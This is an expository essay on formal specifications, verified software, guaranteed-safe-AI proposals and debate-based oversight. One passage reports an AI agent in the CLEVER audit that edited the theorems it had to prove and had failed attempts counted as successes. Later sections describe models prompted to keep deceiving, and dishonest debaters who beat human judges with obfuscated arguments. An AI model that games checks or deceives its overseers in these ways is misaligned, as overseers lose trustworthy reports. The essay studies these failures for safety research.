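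Examples of correct behaviour will not reveal a weak specification either. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 30 times to formalize the task of finding the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returning −1 if there is no such position. Only 5 answers were correct. The most common incorrect version, which appeared 8 times, accepts every right result but also accepts −1 for lists that do have such a position.

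For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the program should return 1, because the only drop is at the 0, in position 1 counting from 0. A buggy program that stops searching one place too early returns −1, and the weak specification accepts this. Testing the specification on right answers can never uncover the fault, so someone has to check whether it rejects a wrong one. Carnap's informal stage, in which people list what a concept should *not* cover, would supply such cases.

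A vote among the 30 answers would have selected the faulty version. Dai and colleagues instead have the model formalize each task separately in two artificial languages with different structures, and accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This reduced shared errors, though two equivalent versions can still describe the wrong task.

AI agents can also weaken the statements they are asked to prove, even on benchmarks designed to test proving ability. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, the Kimi agent often edited protected parts of a file. For instance, it added a condition to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote the specification, and some failed attempts were then reported as successes. Sosso and colleagues responded with software that restored the original text. Alignment researchers could not do the same for "safe", because they have no agreed definition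 to restore.

### Bugs around verified programs

Even with a good specification, a verified program depends on the rest of the trusted computing base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines how much this matters in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of data on several servers and must keep the copies consistent when servers crash or messages arrive late. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocols for this.

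Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and running tests. None was in the protocols, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroyed saved data |
| Specification | 2 | Verification still passed after someone disabled a safeguard |
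| Verification tools | 3 | The tools reported false programs as verified |

The interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the programs ran in. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps would lose the data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the program sent messages through a service that can drop or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with old data.

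One of the 11 bugs involved verified code. A function in Verdi ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. Its developers had proved that the function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues found what they considered a bug in IronFleet's specification, but the developers disagreed. Users of such a system normally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicates, the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap, but they understand linearizability, the formal property they had proved, not to include exactly-once execution.

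The other specification bug made a test in Chapar vacuous. The test was meant to confirm that anyone who can see a post can also see the photo uploaded before it. The programmer had written "post" instead of "photo", so the test only checked for a post that the program had already found.

The most serious tool bug was in the software that managed IronFleet's verification. If the prover crashed, this software failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted a falsehood. The prover included with IronFleet crashed on start-up because its library files were for a different type of processor.

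These results are good evidence for verification as well as against relying on it alone. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year's sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more features and users. The location of the bugs is more informative, since the proofs seem to have kept errors out of the most difficult part of the verified systems, and most of the remaining bugs were around a few hundred lines of interface code. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no interface bugs.

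Another reason to expect verified parts to be more reliable is that a programmer's mistake, which is enough to make an ordinary program fail, cannot by itself make a verified part violate a proved property. The specification or the verifier must also have a matching flaw that hides the mistake.

The study covered only three research prototypes, but developers can use it to decide where to direct their testing. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the interfaces, specifications and tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some verified projects now publish lists of the assumptions their proofs need. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would require proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, and the interface would then be far larger than a few hundred lines.

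Users of a proof assistant have to trust some of its code. In Lean, the kernel that checks proofs is small, but the command native_decide lets a proof rely on the result of a compiled program, so the user must also trust the whole compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. They also describe a fault in older versions of Lean, since fixed, that made a search command report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this fault.

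### A secure handshake and an insecure network

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, is an example from security. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router. This *handshake* confirms that both know the password and gives them a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the handshake was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could still read data sent over WPA2 networks, with what they called a key reinstallation attack.

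The third message of the handshake tells the phone to start using the key, and the fourth confirms that it has done so. If the router does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third again, and many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which reset the counter that makes each packet's encryption different. An attacker could therefore block the fourth message to make the phone encrypt new packets with the same key and counter values as old ones.

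WPA2 encrypts data by combining each bit with a bit from a *keystream*, which the device computes from the key and the counter. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the keystream is 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. If the counter is then reset, the device reuses the keystream, and the message 0010 becomes 0100. An attacker who combines the two encrypted messages in the same way gets 1001, which is also the combination of the two original messages, because the keystream cancels out. If the attacker can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, they can compute the second.

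The attacker never learns the key and never forges a handshake message, so the properties that the earlier proof established still held during the attack. The proof did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. It treated the handshake separately from the encryption that uses the key, and the weakness was in the connection between them.

Device makers could fix the problem by making sure a device installs each key only once. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal analysis of WPA2 that proved such countermeasures work against these attacks. They included key installation and the counters in their model because the attack had shown that both were needed.

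### The Navier–Stokes prize

A statement can also be precise and public for decades and still differ from the question people care about. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force on it. The second equation requires the fluid to keep its volume. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth forever, or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time, which they call *blowup*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

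In the official description of the problem, Charles Fefferman lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers". The two positive statements assert that, with the force f set to zero, every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time. The two negative statements assert that, for some smooth starting flow *and some smooth force*, no such solution exists. In each pair, one statement covers fluid that fills all of space and the other covers fluid whose motion repeats in every direction.

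The negative statements are therefore not the exact opposites of the positive ones. If a fluid can blow up without any force, the corresponding negative statement is true, because f may be zero. But a negative statement could also be true because a force makes some fluid blow up, even if every fluid would stay smooth without one.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It answers the prize question as Fefferman wrote it, but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which is the question many people had in mind.

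Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge answered that question on November 20 with a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that the proof also has a computer-checkable version.

OpenAI did not choose the wording, and the official description openly included the force. The September theorem is a substantial result about fluids, unlike the vacuous statements in the benchmarks. But it shows that a correct answer to even an expert's carefully written statement, with a large prize attached, can leave the more familiar question open.

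Three days after OpenAI's publication, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a more general objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

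## Proposals for provably safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs that cover an AI system's effects on people and the physical world, as well as its software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave proposals for such proofs a common name and structure. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.

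Dalrymple and colleagues propose conclusion-first research on a large scale. They fix the form of the guarantee they want and leave most of the concepts in it to later work. They argue that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper draws a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Failures became rare after engineers developed better theory.

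### The three parts of the guarantee

The framework represents an AI system by its *policy*, which chooses each action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. Judging whether that policy is safe requires three other parts.

| Part | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | The possible next states and observations, with probabilities |
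| Safety specification | A policy and a world model | A number from 0 to 1 for how far the policy meets the requirement |
| Verifier | The same policy and world model | A proof, bound or estimate of that number |

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within a permitted range, for example if the probability of a serious accident is below one in a million. The verifier can check each plan or piece of code that the neural network produces before anyone uses it, instead of analysing the network itself.

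A world model may also return several sets of probabilities if nobody knows which is right. This helps with human behaviour, which is too complex to predict precisely. The model can list everything a pedestrian might do, and the verifier then has to show that a self-driving car is safe in every case. This can make the car too cautious. If the list includes pedestrians who leap in front of moving cars, staying parked may be the only policy that passes.

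The verifier's proof is about the world model, so it applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a system acts once a second and its world model is wrong one time in a million. The guaranteed probability is about 92 percent after a day (86,400 steps) and about 7 percent after 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in the model will be harmless, but the proof doesn't establish this. Someone also has to estimate ε from evidence, because no proof inside the model can supply it.

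Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for limited periods, watching for observations that the world model did not predict, and keeping a simpler backup controller ready. A self-driving car needs a backup because it can't safely switch off in traffic.

### Writing down "do no harm"

The paper's example of a safety specification is that an AI system should never do anything likely to harm a human. An appendix defines harm using a causal model, a set of equations that show how each variable depends on others and what would have happened if one of them had been different. The model assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and includes a *default utility*, the level that is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

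Suppose an AI system can prescribe drug A, which would leave a patient with a utility of 0.6, or drug B, which would leave her with 0.8, and it prescribes A. If the default utility is 0.7, the system has harmed her, but if the default is 0.5, it has not, even though drug B was better. The definition also allows a default of 0, which no outcome can fall below. Every AI system would then provably do no harm, and the theorem would be vacuous.

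Before anyone can use this definition, people have to agree on the default, how to measure a person's welfare, what to do when an action helps one person and hurts another, and which alternative actions count. Causation is difficult too. If two AI systems each open a floodgate, and either gate alone would flood the town, then keeping just one gate shut would not have prevented the flood, so on the simple test neither system caused it. The appendix says that the full definition of causation is more complicated, and it presents its account of harm as a starting point.

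Even after the definition is settled, the world model still has to predict the outcomes. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but verification would then require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

Harm is hard to state formally, so researchers may be tempted to replace it with something easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two guarantees for machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. The ambitious guarantee is that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit for any sequence a customer requests. This requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The modest guarantee is that the machine cannot make *certain* pathogens. A programmer can state that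 today by listing the forbidden sequences and requiring the machine to refuse them.

A machine with the modest guarantee might still make a pathogen that nobody had listed, or a listed one altered enough that it no longer matches. This gap matters most when someone is looking for it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warn that a specification for a capable planner may have to be very accurate. The modest guarantee is still worth having because it blocks the known dangers, but calling the result "a provably safe DNA synthesizer" is a problem if people take that to mean the ambitious guarantee.

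### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that researchers would not obtain strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He did not object to formal verification of software, but he illustrated its limits with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

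For an AI system that acts in the world, Dickson thought the missing pieces were the models and the data to put into them:

- *Models.* To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, he argued, one would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
- *Initial conditions.* A simulation also has to start from the actual state of the body. In 2024 scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

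Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged the second problem in a footnote. They wrote that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They proposed to infer such facts from data and to allow generously for uncertainty. Dickson replied that collecting this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of real projects.

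He also asked how anyone would know that a proof about a machine applies to the machine in front of them. That machine might have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all.

Some of this criticism was aimed at the most ambitious version of the idea. One reader complained that Dickson had attacked a guarantee about all DNA when the 2024 paper also proposed a more modest one about certain pathogens. The paper does propose both. Dickson also said that advocates mostly wanted to guarantee failure rates of zero, but the paper's definition accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing time. This makes the goal more realistic, but such an estimate is much weaker than what most people would understand by "guaranteed".

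### Omohundro's answer

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable rather than having to verify existing ones. A programmer can still write a particular program together with its proof, despite the halting problem.

He also rejected the claim that physics lacks complete rules. He said that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, which experiments connect to the basic laws. Some scientists have started writing such models in Lean.

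A sceptic of Omohundro's view argued that nobody has ever derived how water freezes from quantum theory alone, and that scientists use experiments on larger-scale behaviour to choose their approximations. A defender replied that a large enough computer could in principle calculate the freezing point from the known laws, but added that he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. Having the right laws doesn't help much if the verifier can't compute their consequences for a human body.

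Omohundro's reply is stronger on what to prove. Another participant asked him whether anyone could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He answered that he was concerned with protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, for example by ensuring that software has no security holes and hardware does not leak cryptographic keys. An untrusted AI system could design such software and hardware and supply a proof with each design, and a simple trusted program could check the proofs.

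These targets avoid most of Dickson's objections, since "does not leak the key" needs no model of human biology, but they also cover less. One programmer in the discussion distinguished between proving that a program withstands attacks and proving that it is no threat to anything else. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could affect, including undiscovered bugs.

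The participant who had asked about brains also pointed out that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before they do to be the most dangerous.

### Hatfield-Dodds and Tegmark

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal methods, criticised the proposals in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He had maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test whether their code has the properties they want. He thought formal verification belonged in a portfolio of safety methods, which is also the 2024 paper's position, but that many papers overstated what it could do.

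Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers sometimes simplify the task by treating these parameters as exact real numbers. But computers round them, and he considers conclusions that ignore the rounding irrelevant to the actual model.

He objects that the three-part framework moves the problem, because someone who has proved a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince others that the world model is accurate. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

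Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal argument, but it does not make the beliefs more likely to be true.

Proponents of provably safe AI also argue that if AI systems become capable enough to carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker only needs a model accurate enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs one that is accurate about every plan the system might choose.

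In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that harm should be made impossible under the laws of physics, because even a superintelligent opponent can't break those. He said people would not need to understand the AI system or its proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A complete proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

He proposes to deal with the problem of size by letting a neural network learn a task, extracting the algorithm it has learned, and rewriting that algorithm as ordinary code. He and a colleague did this with a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool produced Python code from the network, and they proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The demonstration is neat, but it relies on an agreed specification of addition, and no such specification exists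 for most of what people want from AI.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some risky systems would remain and someone would still have to make them safe. He also thinks a world with AI tools but no AI agents would be unstable, because anyone can ask a tool what to do next, carry out the answer and repeat.

To deal with competition, Tegmark proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to the rule that companies may not sell a drug without knowing how many patients will suffer side effects. The comparison supports asking developers for numbers more than it supports asking them for proofs, because drug companies get their numbers from trials on patients.

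### A safe policy in the wrong model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that a policy can pass verification against a wrong world model and still be catastrophic. In their example, an agent earns 10 points for honesty, gains 100 for a successful deception and loses 100 if caught. Deception is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. Suppose the agent's model can't represent a chance above 10 percent. Under that model, deception is worth at least 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points, so it looks like the best policy. If the true chance is 90 percent, deception loses 80 points on average, but the agent never learns this because its model can't represent a chance that high.

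Xu and colleagues tested the idea on six families of language models. Models prompted with the overconfident belief kept deceiving almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. Since the prompts supplied the belief, this is weak evidence about what models would come to believe on their own.

The objection is correct, but Dalrymple and colleagues had already stated part of it as a condition of their guarantee. They also keep the verifier's world model separate from the agent's beliefs, so a mistake in those beliefs affects verification only if the world model contains it too. That could easily happen if the agent and the world model learned from the same data.

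Xu and colleagues also object that the framework checks a fixed policy and ignores what the agent learns later. The 2024 definition formally allows a policy to depend on everything the agent has observed, so a policy can include learning, though this makes verification much harder. Xu and colleagues' own definition requires that the agent cannot settle into any unsafe action in the long run. It takes the set of unsafe actions as given, so it also leaves open what counts as harm.

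### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level, as the machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis show. Producing proofs used to be one of the most demanding parts of verification, but it is quickly becoming easier.

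Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about models and specifications, where progress is harder to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help there too, by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. The CLEVER audit gives this some support, but its AI agents could compare each specification with a short description of a small programming task, and nobody can write a comparable description of "harm".

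### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put these ideas into practice in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple directed it at first. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

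In November 2025 the agency announced that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the required abilities. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and verification. Ammann gives a second reason, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

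Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Such methods had not spread to larger systems because writing the proofs took too much effort, an obstacle that AI provers can remove. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme issued a funding call for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams can verify today.

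Other experts have also focused on specific security properties. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what would most improve AI security. Formal verification aimed at preventing particular actions, such as an AI system copying data to the outside without authorisation, ranked ninth in importance.

ARIA's plans are still broad, covering energy grids, medical devices and transport. Ammann mentions one type of specification that would limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This supplies the default that the 2024 definition of harm left unspecified. But doing nothing may be a poor default for a grid controller, since it could mean a blackout, and almost any behaviour would look good by comparison. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions,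 and the programme is funding tools that help people examine them. It also funds research on whose preferences a specification should reflect, and on how an outsider can tell that a proof belongs to the system in question, the problem Dickson raised. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

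## How research programmes respond to counterexamples

When ARIA changed its plans, nobody had shown that the original goal was unreachable. Researchers face a different decision when someone finds a counterexample to their target result. They can abandon the result, redefine its terms, narrow its scope, or find the faulty step in their reasoning. Whether a conclusion-first programme produces knowledge depends largely on which response they choose.

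### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this choice through the history of one theorem. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler proposed that V − E + F = 2 for solids with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Hollowing out a smaller cube inside it, without breaking through the surface, adds 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F becomes 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

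In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), pupils in an imaginary classroom argue about how to respond to counterexamples to a conjecture. One option is to give up the conjecture, while the others keep some version of it.

| Response | Revised theorem | What happens to the hollow cube |
|---|---|---|
| Monster-barring | The formula holds for all polyhedra, and a polyhedron is now a closed surface in one piece | It no longer counts as a polyhedron |
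| Exception-barring, case by case | The formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities | It becomes a listed exception |
| Exception-barring by retreat | The formula holds for all convex polyhedra, which have no dents, tunnels or cavities | It lies outside the theorem |
| Lemma-incorporation | The formula holds for all polyhedra whose surface will stretch flat once one face is gone | It fails a condition that the proof needs |

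*A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) explains that monster-barring treats a counterexample as something nobody had in mind when they stated the conjecture. The theorem keeps its wording, but nobody has learned why Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, failed. Listing known exceptions doesn't protect the theorem from new ones, such as a square picture frame, which has a tunnel and gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Restricting the theorem to convex solids is safe but excludes too much, including an L-shaped block, which is not convex but still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

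Lemma-incorporation requires going back to the proof. If the surface is made of rubber, we can remove one face and stretch the rest flat. This leaves V and E unchanged and lowers F by one, so we need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. We cut every face into triangles by drawing diagonals, each of which adds one edge and one face. Then we remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so V − E + F never changes. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

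The proof's first step fails for the hollow cube. Removing an outer face lets the outer surface lie flat, but the inner surface is still a closed box. The proof relied on a hidden lemma, that removing one face always lets the rest lie flat. Adding this lemma to the theorem as a condition shows exactly which solids the proof covers. It also explains the 4, because the hollow cube has two separate surfaces and each contributes 2.

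In 1970 Lakatos proposed a test for whole research programmes. Scientists in a programme protect a core of ideas by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called the programme *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which are later confirmed, and *degenerating* if they only explain away each failure afterwards. He warned that the test can't be applied instantly, because a degenerating programme may recover. In formal research, the closest thing to a new prediction is a consequence that wasn't used in choosing the new definition or assumption and that can be checked in another way.

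Euler's formula passes this test. Mathematicians studying surfaces found that V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a surface in one piece with g tunnels, which gives 0 for the picture frame. In the 1890s Henri Poincaré derived these values from *Betti numbers*, which roughly count a shape's separate pieces, independent loops and enclosed spaces. Monster-barring also had some merit here, since the later theory does treat polyhedra as surfaces.

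### The Weil conjectures

In 1949 André Weil published conjectures about how many solutions equations have in finite number systems, such as arithmetic modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 matters. He proposed that the counts follow a pattern governed by the Betti numbers of the shape the same equations describe over the complex numbers.

Take y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 5. Trying every x from 0 to 4 gives 8 solutions, and mathematicians add one "at infinity", which makes 9. Over the complex numbers the equation describes the surface of a doughnut, with Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. For such a shape, the count should be

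5 + 1 − (α + β),

where α and β are two numbers whose product is 5. Here α + β must be −3. In the larger system with 25 elements, the count should be 25 + 1 − (α² + β²). Since α² + β² = (−3)² − 2 × 5 = −1, the prediction is 27, which anyone can confirm by trying all 25 values of x. (Weil had already proved his conjectures for curves like this one.)

Weil saw that much of the pattern would follow from a *cohomology theory*, a systematic way of computing Betti numbers, if one with the familiar rules existed for finite number systems. None existed yet, so mathematicians knew what properties they wanted the theory to have and what theorem they wanted to prove before they had a definition. Jean-Pierre Serre then found that no theory with ordinary rational numbers as coefficients could have all these properties, because certain curves have symmetries that such a theory could not represent. Alexander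 Grothendieck, Michael Artin and others dropped the requirement of rational coefficients and in the 1960s built étale cohomology, which uses a different kind of number. Pierre Deligne used it to complete the proof of Weil's conjectures in 1974.

The response to Serre's obstacle resembles lemma-incorporation because it changed exactly the requirement that had failed. Nobody could have rescued the programme by redefining cohomology to suit themselves, because counting solutions does not involve cohomology. Bernard Dwork proved one of the conjectures in 1960 by another method. Étale cohomology also solved problems it was not built for. In 1976, for example, Deligne and George Lusztig used it to construct representations of large families of finite groups.

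### Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s David Hilbert wanted to protect mathematics from contradictions like those found in set theory. He proposed to write mathematics as a formal system with exact axioms and rules, then prove that the system never yields a contradiction. The proof should use only *finitary* reasoning, meaning concrete operations on finite strings of symbols, because nobody doubted such reasoning.

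In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If such a system contains all finitary reasoning, the finitary proof of its consistency that Hilbert sought cannot exist. Gödel could show this because "formal system", "proof" and "consistent" had exact meanings by then.

Hilbert's programme had no precise definition of "finitary", and its defenders relied on that vagueness. Gödel noted that some finitary proofs might not fit inside the system. Hilbert wrote in 1934 that Gödel's result only called for a sharper use of the finitary standpoint. Gerhard Gentzen's response was more productive. In 1936 he proved that arithmetic is consistent by adding one explicit principle, a form of induction along an infinite ordering called ε₀, and he later showed that arithmetic cannot prove this principle. Logicians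 went on to measure the strength of other systems in the same way, and this work became a branch of logic even though Hilbert's goal could not be reached as he had stated it.

### AI safety via debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. The aim is to show that honesty is the winning strategy. That result depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they wrote that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

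They supported the idea with a theorem in which a fast computer program replaces the human judge. If both debaters play perfectly, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof.

One of their examples is counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims 4 below 8, which is true, and 3 from 8 to 15, where there are only 2. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice must split its total in the same way. After four rounds she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 15, is prime, and the judge can check it. Doubling the range adds only one round.

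Bob has to know at each step which half contains the false count. For a large range he would have to count the primes himself, which he can do because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called such arguments "analogies only" and said that debate would need extensive testing with people. In their first test, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit beforehand, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

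### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest side found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. For instance, some debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, so the new rules let opponents question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. Lakatos's pupils could not alter the cube, but designers of a debate can change its rules and still pursue the same goal.

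None of the rule changes stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found a prime factor. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might notice how much harder it is to factor a number than to test whether it is prime. But as far as they could tell, similar arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying, and those were hard to distinguish from honest arguments.

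The 2018 theorem remained true, because a debater with unlimited computing power can always find the mistake. The step from the theorem to real debaters failed because it relied on a hidden lemma that anyone who knows an argument is wrong can find out where. Barnes and Christiano identified this lemma but had no repair for it, and their response was close to surrender. They wrote that their original hope had been "overly optimistic" and that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search at random, or robust enough to be correct unless it contained many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

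### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step of her reasoning instead of dividing her claim into smaller ones. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. It proves that an honest debater needs only a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the conclusion is not too sensitive to individual judgements, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

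The 2023 protocol also solves a problem that the 2018 paper left open. If a question involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose "random" events that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely result. To prevent this, Alice states the probability of each event, and each debater contributes a random number that helps decide whether it happens, so neither can steer the outcome.

Three assumptions came with these results:

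- *Alice can write a complete argument whose every step a person could check.* Developers can try this on a given task, and a failure is visible.
- *The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.* Developers can compare the predictions with people's answers.
- *The conclusion is not too sensitive.* If the probabilities of human answers shift slightly, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most K times as much. Testers can find violations of this, but they can't rule them out, because the condition covers every possible pattern of answers.

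The number of human judgements required grows with K². Even for K = 1, the protocol as printed requires millions of judgements to settle one disputed step, so a number that complexity theory treats as constant can still be too large to be practical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants, but Lean can't check the theorem's assumptions about people.

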